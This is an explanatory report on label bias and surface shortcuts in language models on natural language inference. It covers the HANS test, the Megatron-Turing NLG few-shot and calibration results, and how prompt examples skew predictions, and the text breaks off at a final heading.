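# Correcting inference biases in language models with few-shot examples and shifted class means

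## Natural language inference, surface shortcuts and label bias

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is. Researchers have used NLI since the mid-2000s to test whether programs understand what sentences mean, but programs have often done well on it for reasons other than understanding.

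A language model can go wrong on NLI in two ways that look alike in its answers. It may favour one answer regardless of the sentences, or it may rely on surface similarity, such as how many words the sentences share. Researchers have tried two simple corrections. One puts a few solved examples before the question, and the other estimates how much the model favours each answer before seeing the sentences and subtracts that from the answer's score. How well they work depends heavily on which fault the model has.

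Much of the work on NLI uses the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), a crowdsourced collection with 392,702 training pairs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, quote three short ones:

- "Finally she turned back to him." / "She turned to him." The label is entailment.
- "You outwitted me." / "You have never outwitted me." The label is contradiction.
- "okay well i live in Carrollton" / "I have a house in Carrollton." The label is neutral, since the speaker might rent a flat.

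These labels are human judgements, and annotators can disagree. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced the older Stanford corpus. For one pair in it, three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. Many tests avoid the hardest disputes by merging contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment.

### Reading an answer from label words

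A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To get a judgment about entailment, the experimenter has to set up the text so that the next word gives the answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, did this for two-way questions by giving the options meaningful names such as "True" and "False" and comparing how likely the model made each.

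To test a language model on NLI, the experimenter writes a prompt that contains the premise, then the hypothesis with a question such as "True or False?", and ends with "Answer:". Solved examples in the same format, called shots, may come first, so a prompt with two of them is two-shot and a prompt with none is zero-shot. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the format with film reviews: "Subpar acting." with the answer Negative, "Beautiful film." with the answer Positive, and then "Amazing." with the answer left blank. The experimenter runs the model once on the whole prompt and chooses the label word with the higher probability at the blank. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) gives the same rule for any number of labels, which is to choose the label with the highest probability given the input and its context.

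With two labels, one number holds everything the decision uses. Call it the label log-odds:

s(x) = log [ P("True" | x) / P("False" | x) ]

Here x stands for the sentence pair together with the rest of the prompt. The model's answer is "True" when s(x) is above zero and "False" when it is below. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.30 and "False" 0.20. The ratio is 1.5, so s(x) is its natural logarithm, about 0.41, and the answer is "True". The remaining probability of 0.50 is spread over words that are not answers and doesn't affect the calculation. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, call the same quantity "separation" and point out that it equals the difference between the two words' raw scores (logits), because the divisor that turns scores into probabilities is the same for both and cancels. Because s(x) is a log-odds,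 anything that multiplies the odds of "True" by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to s(x), which is the form a constant preference takes.

### HANS and the heuristics it exposes

A high score on MNLI does not reveal how a system reached its answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems trained on MNLI had picked up rules of thumb about sentence structure, and built a test set on which those rules fail half the time. They named it Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, or HANS. It targets three heuristics:

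- **Lexical overlap:** assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The heuristic wrongly accepts "The doctors visited the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- **Subsequence:** assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the string "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced.
- **Constituent:** assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept" without asserting it.

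The heuristics nest. Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap.

The MNLI training data gives a system good statistical reason to learn these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and found that 2,158 supported the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradicted it. For the constituent heuristic, 1,004 pairs supported it and 58 contradicted it. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a system can handle them by learning something about the word "not" without giving up the heuristic.

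For each of the three heuristics, the test has five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each of these 30 templates generated 1,000 pairs, for 30,000 in all, half of them entailments. McCoy and colleagues chose a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject or object of the verbs, so that no system could reject a swapped sentence because it sounded absurd, as "the books read the students" does. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction. They used two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is often unclear whether their non-entailed pairs are contradictions or neutral.

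Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, so a system that follows the lexical overlap heuristic labels all 30,000 pairs "entailment". It gets every entailed pair right and every other pair wrong, so its overall accuracy is 50%, about what random guessing would score. Results on HANS need to be reported separately for each label, because overall accuracy can't distinguish this bias from guessing.

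The 2019 results came close to this extreme. McCoy and colleagues tested four systems, the strongest of which was BERT, a Google language model that they had fine-tuned on MNLI, meaning that they had continued its training on those pairs and so adjusted its weights. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS it did this:

| Heuristic | Accuracy where entailment is correct | Accuracy where non-entailment is correct |
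|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The six figures average about 55%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, like the doctors and the lawyer above. Unlike BERT, crowd workers scored about the same on both kinds of pairs in a sample of HANS, with 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others, for an average of 76%. Three linguists averaged 97%.

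BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, since earlier work had found it good at telling subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI, the retrained BERT scored essentially 100% in all six groups. So BERT's errors came mostly from learning shortcuts that worked on MNLI. What BERT learned from MNLI also depended a good deal on chance. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on the subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%.

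The finding no longer applies to the strongest models, but it has held up for the systems it concerned. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI again and got about 52% accuracy on HANS, and about 74% with RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. They also provided causal evidence, which can't be obtained from accuracy alone. They had another model rewrite sentence pairs to remove the word overlap while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and BERT's probability for "entailment" dropped.

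### Label bias and shortcuts

Reif and Schwartz define label bias as a tendency to assign higher probability to certain answers regardless of the input. A shortcut, by contrast, is a surface feature of the input that the model uses in place of the relation it is asked about, and its effect comes and goes with the feature. One can think of the label log-odds as a sum of three parts:

s(x) = r(x) + b + h(x)

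The part r(x) tracks whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The label bias b is a single number for a given prompt, though it may change with the prompt's examples or wording. The shortcut's effect, h(x), varies from pair to pair. We can't observe these three parts directly in a model, but separating them makes clear what each kind of fault does.

In an invented example, a sound model scores +2 on every entailed pair and −2 on every other pair. One copy has a label bias of +3 toward "True". Another copy has a shortcut that adds 3 when all of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise and subtracts 3 otherwise.

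| Premise / hypothesis | Entailed? | Sound model | With label bias | With shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot and the nurse sang. / The nurse sang. | yes | +2 | +5 | +5 |
| The pilot thanked the nurse. / The nurse thanked the pilot. | no | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| The pilot adopted a puppy. / Somebody took in an animal. | yes | +2 | +5 | −1 |
| The pilot adopted a puppy. / It rained all night. | no | −2 | +1 | −5 |

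Both damaged copies get two of the four pairs right. The first answers "True" to everything, and subtracting 3 from each of its scores makes all four answers right. The second scores the swapped sentence about the nurse higher than the good inference about the puppy, so subtracting the same number from all four scores cannot make both of those answers right.

On the first two rows the damaged copies are identical, and HANS contains only pairs of that kind. Because every hypothesis in HANS overlaps fully with its premise, a shortcut based on overlap adds roughly the same amount each time and looks like a constant bias. A model that answers "True" throughout HANS may therefore have either fault or both, and a correction that raises its score there does not by itself show which one it corrected. BERT's 84% on MNLI, an ordinary test with three labels, rules out a large constant preference for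 "entailment". A prompted model needs a similar check on ordinary pairs.

The literature does not consistently distinguish shortcuts from label bias. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, lists "label bias" among the other names for shortcut learning. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) separates a bias that depends on the length of the input from one that depends on the length of the label. Only the first varies between inputs, so only the first would count as a shortcut here.

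### Two meanings of calibration

Correcting for label bias is usually called "calibration", but the word has an older meaning in statistics. There, a classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Zhao and colleagues instead use the word in the sense of resetting a kitchen scale that shows 200 grams when empty, and a footnote in their paper warns readers of the difference. Their method borrows its formula from the older kind of calibration, which adds to the confusion.

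Statistical calibration and the absence of label bias are separate properties. Multiplying every label's log-odds by ten changes no decisions and gives neither label an advantage, but it makes the stated confidence far too high. Conversely, if nine out of ten pairs in some application are entailments, a model that leans toward "True" before reading the sentences may be statistically well calibrated. In this report, calibration means correcting the label scores so that no label has an advantage before the model reads the sentences.

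### Why few-shot prompting looked like a way out

Brown and colleagues argued that the risk of learning spurious patterns grows with the expressive power of the model and the narrowness of its training data. Fine-tuning combines the two by adjusting a very large model on one small, peculiar dataset. In MNLI, for example, eight examples support the lexical overlap shortcut for every one that contradicts it. Few-shot prompting shows the model a handful of examples without changing its weights, so Brown and colleagues listed a "reduced potential to learn an overly narrow distribution" among its advantages.

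The argument is reasonable but has gaps, some of which they saw themselves. They noted that even a zero-shot prompt doesn't protect against spurious correlations that are widespread in the pre-training text. Word overlap could easily be one of these, because sentences that share most of their words usually do agree. The examples in a prompt are also a tiny sample of the task, and a model might draw the wrong lesson from them without any change to its weights. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) tested this possibility by planting shortcut patterns in the examples. GPT-3 was also not good at NLI, which its authors named among the tasks where few-shot performance struggled.

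*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a prompted model with 530 billion parameters still relied on word overlap by default on HANS. Adding few-shot examples and shifting its scores greatly improved its accuracy. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that this reliance was common in newer models too.

Prompted models are also more prone than fine-tuned BERT to a constant preference for one label. BERT's final layer learned how much weight to give each label from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, and a strong constant preference would have lowered its accuracy throughout training. A prompted model is not trained this way. Its labels are two ordinary words, and any preference for "True" or "False" that it picked up from its training text or from the examples in the prompt becomes part of s(x).

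## The Megatron-Turing NLG experiment on HANS

Microsoft and NVIDIA built the language model Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (MT-NLG) together and tested it on HANS without any fine-tuning. They reported the experiment in January 2022, in Section 6 and an appendix of *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. Solved examples and a shifted decision threshold together raised the model's accuracy from about 52% to 78.6%. The remaining errors still favored one answer over the other, and which answer they favored depended on the grammar of the sentences.

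### The model, the prompt and the starting point

MT-NLG has about three times as many parameters as GPT-3. The team trained it to predict the next token on 270 billion tokens of web pages, books, news, scientific papers and code. They saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training and tested several on HANS to see the effect of further training. Before training, they removed passages that matched their test tasks, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

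HANS has a training set of 30,000 pairs built from the same 30 templates as its test pairs. The team calls these templates subcases. Each subcase determines both the grammar and the right answer, so every pair from the subject-object swap subcase, for instance, is a non-entailment. The team evaluated the model on every test pair and took the prompt examples from the training set.

The paper describes the HANS prompt only as similar to the one used for another NLI test. The developers' blog post announcing the model, also called *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, gives an example. The premise is "The banker forgot that the judge advised the professors." and the question is "The judge advised the professors. True or False?" The model continued with "True", which is correct, since a person can only forget something that happened. The post's other HANS example is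 also an entailment that the model got right, so a model that always answered "True" would have got both right too.

The team found no published scores for prompted models on HANS, so they ran GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, for comparison. The paper and the blog post give different scores for MT-NLG:

| Model | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (paper) | 54.79% | 49.92% | 49.79% |
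| MT-NLG (paper) | 51.61% | 60.01% | 73.16% |
| MT-NLG (blog post) | 60.7% | 64.9% | 70.2% |

With no examples in the prompt, MT-NLG did slightly worse than GPT-2, a model about 350 times smaller. Their accuracy diverged only when the prompt contained solved examples. GPT-2 stayed near chance however many examples it was given.

The zero-shot scores in the paper and the blog post differ by nine points, and the team does not explain why. They warn that models like this can be very sensitive to the format of the prompt, so a change of wording may be the cause. The few-shot scores are also hard to compare, because the blog post mentions four examples for HANS, while the paper does not say how many were used for its 73.16%. Differences of two or three points between settings in this experiment are therefore weak evidence unless something else supports them.

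### What the first two examples changed

For most checkpoints, accuracy peaked at two examples. The team attributes this partly to the model's average probability on the two answer words, "True" and "False", which rose from 70% in total with no examples to 100% with two. They also say that the examples let the model correct a strong built-in preference for one of the two labels.

If the team scored HANS by picking the likelier label word, as they describe for similar tasks, only the change in preference between the two words can account for the gain in accuracy. The label log-odds depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on their total. The rise in that total from 70% to 100% shows that the model had learned what kind of answer to give, but it cannot by itself correct a wrong answer.

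A strong preference for one label would explain the zero-shot score, because a model that gives the same answer to every HANS pair scores exactly 50%. The team does not report which label MT-NLG favoured at zero shots, and their wording is consistent with different checkpoints favouring different labels.

Two examples are also too few to teach English grammar, and in the team's standard setup neither came from the same subcase as the test pair. The model probably already had much of the grammatical knowledge, and the examples removed something that had hidden it.

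Beyond the first few examples, only the largest and best-trained models kept improving. Language models use a mechanism called self-attention to determine which earlier words matter for predicting the next one. The team guesses that extra examples draw a weak model's attention away from the pair in question, while a strong model can still pick out the relevant examples. They did not test this.

On ANLI, a three-way NLI test built by people looking for pairs that fool models, examples helped much less than on HANS. MT-NLG scored 36.6% with no examples, 39.7% with one and 39.6% with more. The team suggests that one example was enough to show the format and that further ones were barely related to the pair being tested. HANS pairs are much more alike, with a small shared vocabulary and short, plain sentences, so even an example from a different subcase resembles the test pair.

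### Matched and unmatched examples

The team chose prompt examples for HANS in two ways. In the "sanitized" setup, no example could come from the same subcase as the test pair. For example, if the test pair involved a subject-object swap, the prompt contained no swaps. In the other setup, examples could come from any subcase. The team used the sanitized setup for all their HANS results unless they noted otherwise.

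Accuracy rose substantially with more examples when the filtering rule was not used, but tended to fall with more examples when it was, although they still helped the fully trained checkpoint. The team reports no accuracy figures for the unfiltered setup, so the size of the difference is unknown.

More examples help in the unfiltered setup partly because each one may come from the same subcase as the test pair. If the examples are an even random draw from the 30 subcases, the chance of at least one match is about 7% with two shots and 66% with 32. Because every pair in a subcase has the same right answer, a matching example reveals that answer. A model given "The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators" and the answer "False" can copy the answer to the next swapped pair without working out who did what to whom. Higher accuracy with matched examples may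 reflect this copying more than better parsing.

The filter may also have made the sanitized test slightly too hard. Fifteen subcases are entailments and fifteen are not, so removing the test pair's own subcase leaves 14 with the same label as the test pair and 15 with the other label. If the team drew evenly from the remaining subcases, the prompts contained slightly more examples with the other label on average. The imbalance is small, but the team also found that the mix of labels in the examples strongly affects the answers.

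McCoy and colleagues ran a fine-tuning version of this comparison in 2019. They retrained BERT on MNLI plus HANS-like pairs from 24 of the 30 subcases and tested it on the other six, repeating this five times so that each subcase was left out once. BERT did well on some of the subcases it hadn't trained on. It got all the subject-object swaps right, and 93% of the non-entailed pairs with a relative clause on the subject, such as the premise "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" with the hypothesis "The senator saw the actor".

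When the extra training data had non-entailed passive sentences but no entailed ones, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. When the only passives in the data were entailed, it scored 0% on non-entailed passives. BERT had probably learned that a passive premise always takes the label it had seen with passives.

MT-NLG's sanitized prompts could mislead it in the same way, because the filter removes only the test pair's own subcase and leaves the opposite-label version of the same construction in the pool. If the 32 examples are drawn evenly from the 29 other subcases, about two prompts in three would include that version. MT-NLG still got 74.6% of entailed passives and 94.7% of non-entailed ones right, so it was much less prone than BERT to tie a construction to a single answer. However, a few examples in a prompt influence a model less than thousands of training pairs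 do.

### From 70.2% to 78.6%

With two examples in the standard setup, MT-NLG scored 70.2%. The team then varied the examples. Accuracy was best when they shuffled or alternated the labels, but the proportion of labels mattered more than their order. The model was much more likely to call a new pair a non-entailment when the prompt contained more non-entailments. When both examples were what the team calls "negative", accuracy rose to 73%.

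In this paper the "positive" class is non-entailment, so the "negative" examples are entailments, whose answer is "True". The prompt that raised accuracy contained two "True" answers and no "False" one, which pushes a model toward "True". Half the test pairs are entailments, so this push raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers on entailed pairs than it makes wrong on non-entailed ones. The gain therefore suggests that MT-NLG had been answering "True" too rarely when given two ordinary examples.

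The team does not draw this inference. It is also surprising, because all three HANS heuristics push a model toward "True", and the team writes that the model was at first very susceptible to them. Both could hold if, in the sum s(x) = r(x) + b + h(x), the shortcut term h(x) was positive on most HANS pairs but the label bias b was negative enough to outweigh it. The lean may also have changed between zero shots and two. But the evidence for the inference is a single gain of 2.8 points, without accuracy for each label at two shots or repeated draws of the examples.

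The team reports that adding examples changed the mean, variance and skewness of the model's predictions. Accuracy was highest, at 78.6%, when they combined more examples with a shifted decision threshold, which with two labels is equivalent to shifting the labels' mean scores. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed to the 8.4-point gain over the two-shot result. Some of the gain might have come from the extra examples alone, since the few-shot score of 73.16% is already 3 points above the two-shot one, and nothing in the paper indicates that it includes a shift.

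### Accuracy by subcase

The appendix lists the fully trained model's accuracy on each of the 30 subcases, with 32 examples in the prompt and the means of its predictions shifted to counteract its preference for one label. Each subcase has 1,000 test pairs, so the accuracy on the whole test is the plain average of the 30 figures, which is 75.4% (76.2% on non-entailments and 74.6% on entailments). The 78.6% result must therefore come from a different setting.

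The two labels look well balanced overall, but not when the subcases are grouped by heuristic. The last column below is the share of pairs to which the model answered "True", which follows from the two accuracies. A model with no errors would have 50% in every row.

| Heuristic | Accuracy on non-entailments | Accuracy on entailments | Share of "True" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 97.5% | 63.8% | 33% |
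| Subsequence | 60.9% | 84.0% | 62% |
| Constituent | 70.3% | 76.1% | 53% |
| All pairs | 76.2% | 74.6% | 49% |

After the shift, the model answered "True" almost exactly half the time across the whole test, as intended. But this balance came from errors in opposite directions. The model still answered "True" much too rarely on the lexical overlap pairs, where the hypothesis rearranges or skips over words of the premise, and too often on the subsequence pairs, where the hypothesis is an unbroken string from the premise. A preference that was the same for every input would have tilted all three types of pairs the same way, so the remaining bias depended on the form of the sentences.

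The team's explanation is that a hypothesis that copies part of the premise word for word looks more like it than one that reorders its words, so the model is more inclined to infer entailment. The constituent row fits this explanation less well, because those hypotheses are also word-for-word copies, yet the model's answers on them were nearly balanced. Perhaps words such as "unless", "probably" and "said", which come before the copied clause in many of these premises, gave the model a useful cue.

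Accuracy on individual subcases ranged from 26.2% to 99.3%. It was lowest on NP/S sentences, in which the words after the verb look at first like its object but turn out to begin a new clause. "The managers heard the secretary resigned" does not entail "The managers heard the secretary", but MT-NLG answered "True" to about 74% of such pairs. Accuracy was highest on non-entailed conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists". On entailed conjunctions, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" paired with "The secretaries saw the actors", MT-NLG correctly answered "True" only 45.6% of the time.

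NP/S pairs and entailed conjunctions therefore need opposite corrections, so no single threshold can fix both. Raising the threshold for answering "True" would help with the NP/S pairs but make the model get more of the conjunctions wrong, and lowering it would do the reverse.

### Telling entailed pairs from similar non-entailed ones

MT-NLG's 97.5% accuracy on the subject-object swaps is weak evidence of grammatical understanding, because the model was biased toward "False" on all lexical overlap pairs. A model with a strong enough bias of this kind would get every swap right without reading the sentences carefully. Many HANS constructions appear in both an entailed and a non-entailed version, so a better check is how much more often the model answers "True" to the entailed version.

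The table below gives these rates for seven constructions, with the 2019 BERT results from McCoy and colleagues alongside.

| Construction | MT-NLG: "True" on entailed pairs | MT-NLG: "True" on non-entailed pairs | BERT: "True" on entailed pairs | BERT: "True" on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passives | 75% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Conjoined nouns, lexical overlap | 46% | 1% | 77% | 61% |
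| Adverbs ("certainly" / "probably") | 93% | 30% | 100% | 92% |
| Clause under a verb ("remembered" / "said") | 82% | 21% | 99% | 78% |
| Inside a subordinate clause ("because" / "unless") | 79% | 19% | 100% | 50% |
| Beside a subordinate clause ("although" / "unless") | 55% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Joined clauses ("and" / "or") | 72% | 44% | 100% | 99% |

BERT answered "True" to every passive pair, whether or not the first sentence implied the second, while MT-NLG separated the two kinds by about 70 points. MT-NLG also distinguished between adverbs, and the team reports that it could tell verbs that imply the clause after them, such as "forgot" and "knew", from verbs that do not, such as "claimed" and "thought". Nobody had shifted BERT's scores, so some of its knowledge may have been hidden, as MT-NLG's was at zero shots. Even so, a model that relied only on word overlap could not produce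 gaps of 60 or 70 points between sentences that use the same construction.

On sentences with conjoined nouns, MT-NLG answered "True" to 46% of the entailed pairs and about 1% of the others. It distinguished them well, but its scores for both were too low for the threshold in use. The team was surprised by the low accuracy on the entailed pairs and took it as a sign that human intuitions about what is easy for a language model may be limited. The model had more serious trouble with "although" and "unless". "Although the secretaries slept, the judges danced" entails that the judges danced, but "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" does not entail that the doctors resigned. The model answered "True" to 55% of the first kind and 35% of the second, so it was still guessing much of the time.

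The team also writes that the subcases where MT-NLG did poorly were mostly ones people find confusing, but only two of the six weakest subcases fit that description. One is NP/S. The other has a past participle without "who were", as in "The senators paid in the office danced", and the model scored 47.1% on that subcase. The remaining four are two kinds of entailed conjunction, the "although" sentences, and clauses joined by "or". Few adult readers would be confused by "Although the secretaries slept, the judges danced".

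One type of confusing sentence is also a counterexample. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin. MT-NLG was 76.9% accurate on the HANS subcase with this structure, well above its average on non-entailed subsequences.

Overall accuracy overstates how closely the model resembled humans. It scored 74.6% on entailments and 76.2% on non-entailments, nearly matching the crowd workers on HANS, but the team had adjusted its output scores to produce that balance, whereas the workers needed no correction.

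### What the paper leaves out

The team describes the shift in two phrases and gives no formula. The main text has "differentially shifting distribution means by taking into account unconditional prediction probabilities", and the appendix has normalising the prediction distributions "by shifting their means". "Differentially" presumably means by a different amount for each label. It can hardly mean by a different amount for each subcase, because all examples in a subcase have the same right answer, and centring their scores separately would push accuracy toward 50%.

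They also do not say which inputs they used to estimate the unconditional probabilities. They could have used a prompt with no sentence pair, averaged the predictions over the test pairs, or used some other set. After the shift, 49% of the answers are "True", which is consistent with an estimate from HANS itself because its labels are exactly balanced, but another method could also have landed near 50% by chance. If they did use the test pairs, the correction would be harder to repeat for a user who has no such collection or does not know how often each answer is right.

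The paper also does not give the number of examples behind the 78.6% result or explain how the team chose the threshold. If they picked the threshold that maximized accuracy on the labelled test pairs, a user without labels could not expect to reach 78.6%. If they instead derived it from unconditional probabilities, which requires no labels, 78.6% is a fair estimate of the method's accuracy on HANS.

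The most serious gap is the absence of subcase results for the 32-shot prompts from before the shift. The team writes that the model's strong biases at first made it very susceptible to the three heuristics and that the correction drastically improved its performance. Without the earlier results, readers cannot tell whether the shift raised accuracy evenly or raised it on some subcases while lowering it on others. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because a shift toward "False" can only help on non-entailments and hurt on entailments, and a shift toward "True" does the opposite. The team also ran no comparable test of the same shift on ordinary sentence pairs, which would have helped to show which of the two faults the shift had corrected.

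### The team's two conclusions

The team concludes, optimistically, that MT-NLG can consistently take many grammatical rules into account when it draws inferences, without being trained for the task. The paired constructions support this for passives, adverbs and verbs that take a clause. The zero-shot score of 51.61% did not reveal this ability. The evidence is weak for sentences with "although" or "or", and there is none for NP/S. The team acknowledges in the appendix that the model still relied at least partly on the heuristics after the correction.

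Contrary to what Brown and colleagues had hoped, the Megatron-Turing team found that learning from examples in the prompt "does not automatically circumvent" overfitting to narrow datasets, because the model did best when the examples resembled the test pairs in both type and label proportions. They compare this to ordinary training, where a model also does best on data like its training data.

The 73% result and the large changes in the model's predictions support the claim about label proportions. The evidence for the claim about types is a comparison without published numbers, in which the matched examples also revealed the answer. If anything, this flaw makes the warning more practical. Someone who picks prompt examples from the same source as the test questions may see accuracy rise because the model recognises a pattern, and then lose the gain on questions of a new type. The fully trained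 checkpoint was an exception because it improved even with examples from other subcases, and the team suggests that larger models with more training may generalise better from mismatched examples.

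## How examples in the prompt change the distribution of predictions

When the Megatron-Turing team added examples to the HANS prompt, the model put all its probability on "True" and "False", and the mix of labels in the examples shifted its answers toward one or the other. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues measured three such biases separately in GPT-3 on simpler tasks and named them. Majority label bias favours labels that appear often in the examples, recency bias favours labels that appear late, and common token bias favours words that were frequent in the pretraining text.

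### Moving probability onto the label words

With no examples, a model spreads some of its probability over words that are not permitted answers. A few examples stop this. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) showed how strong the effect is by replacing the labels in the examples with five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". The task was to decide whether a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", fitted a dog or a cat, and each prompt had eight examples. Given a new description of a dog, four models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". When all eight examples had the same nonsense label, the models put more than 92% on it.

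This matters if experimenters let the model write freely and mark any word other than a label as wrong, but not if they read the answer from the label log-odds, which change only when something favours one label over the other.

### Label proportions

Zhao and colleagues tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on film-review sentences, half positive and half negative. With four examples in the prompt, the model heavily favored whichever label had more of them. A single example is the extreme case, since the prompt then shows only one label. On DBPedia, a test of sorting texts into 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating the example's topic. The bias also appeared when GPT-3 had to complete facts such as "Obama was born in". It repeated one of the four answers in the prompt 50.2% of the time, although the correct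 answer was among those four only 24.7% of the time.

Newer models still have this bias, although the size of the effect is hard to predict. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured it in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which they used to grade another model's answers to questions about videos. The grader saw four graded examples and then replied "Yes" or "No" to each answer. The answers stayed the same throughout, so only the examples could change the grades. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the 200 answers from one benchmark. The grader did this:

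| "Yes" examples out of four | Answers accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

With three "Yes" examples the grader made 73 errors, within the range for the other example sets (63 to 82). The skewed examples turned wrong rejections into wrong acceptances, as moving a decision threshold would, without making the grader much better or worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

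Three "No" examples did not cause a matching drop in acceptance. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the grader already favored "Yes", so the "No" examples first had to offset that bias. This explanation fits poorly with the results for balanced prompts, where the grader accepted about as many answers as people did. Another possibility is that many rejected answers scored just below the threshold and few accepted ones scored just above it, so equal shifts in score changed unequal numbers of grades. The experiment also used only one set of examples for each skew, and the set with three "Yes" examples had a different mix of question types. The pattern was the same on a second benchmark, where the grader accepted 83.0% of answers and people accepted 63.5%, but that test used the same four sets of examples.

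In Liu's experiment, the bias toward the wrong label grew with each added example of that label, and then jumped. Qwen3-8B classified 86% of the dog descriptions correctly when the labels were balanced, 42% when seven of the eight examples were labelled "cat", and none when all eight were. A model can apparently still recover some of the task from a single example of the other label. Guo and Yuan note, citing earlier work, that how much skew a model can tolerate varies widely between models and tasks.

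### The order of the examples

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the order of the examples could matter as much as the choice of examples. Reordering the same four film-review examples could move GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. When a prompt had three positive examples followed by one negative, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, so the last label had more influence than the majority label. On the fact-completion task, the model overpredicted the first and second answers in the prompt by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14.3 points and the fourth by 16.1 points. Accuracy still varied widely between prompts with 16 examples.

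Later work on newer models has also found the opposite effect, a bias away from the last label. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced both effects to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads attend from the question to the examples and copy the labels of those whose class matches. They attend more to later examples, which produces recency bias. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call "brakes", lower the score of the last label. When they disabled 24 brake heads, the effect of the reader heads dominated and the model preferred whichever label came last.

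The balance between the two groups depends on the length of the prompt. With six examples, the group that pushes against the last label is stronger, so the model leans away from that label. With twelve, the two groups roughly cancel on average, but on half of the prompts, reordering the examples still changed the log-odds of the right answer by more than 1, which multiplies or divides the odds by at least 2.7.

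Adding examples to a prompt reduces the effect of random ordering, but a bad arrangement can still lower accuracy. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting promotions of illicit goods and services, found that order affected accuracy most when the prompt had few examples, and that accuracy became more stable as examples were added. Grouping the examples by label still lowered accuracy with 32 or more examples, and the false alarm rate changed depending on which label was nearest to the question.

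### Frequent label words

Common token bias occurs even when the prompt contains no examples. The 14 topics in DBPedia are equally frequent, but GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between how often a label's name appears on the web and how often GPT-3 chose it with no examples. The wording around the question also biases predictions. In *Towards Informative Few-Shot Prompt with Maximum Information Gain for In-Context Learning*, Liu and Wang (2023) replaced the review in their film-review prompt with a meaningless string, and the model gave "positive" a probability above 90%.

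Examples can reduce this advantage by showing which words count as answers, but the proportion and order of their labels also bias the predictions. If every question follows the same examples and wording, these preferences stay roughly constant across questions and add up to the label bias b in the sum s(x) = r(x) + b + h(x). Zhao and colleagues saw this in one of their film-review prompts. GPT-3 gave nearly every review a high probability of being positive, but the truly positive reviews still tended to score higher than the negative ones. Raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.50 to 0.68, a shift of about 0.75 in log-odds, gave 94% accuracy. They chose this cut-off using the correct answers, so 94% is the best accuracy that a shift can achieve on that prompt.

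### Surprise as a signal of how far the prior moves

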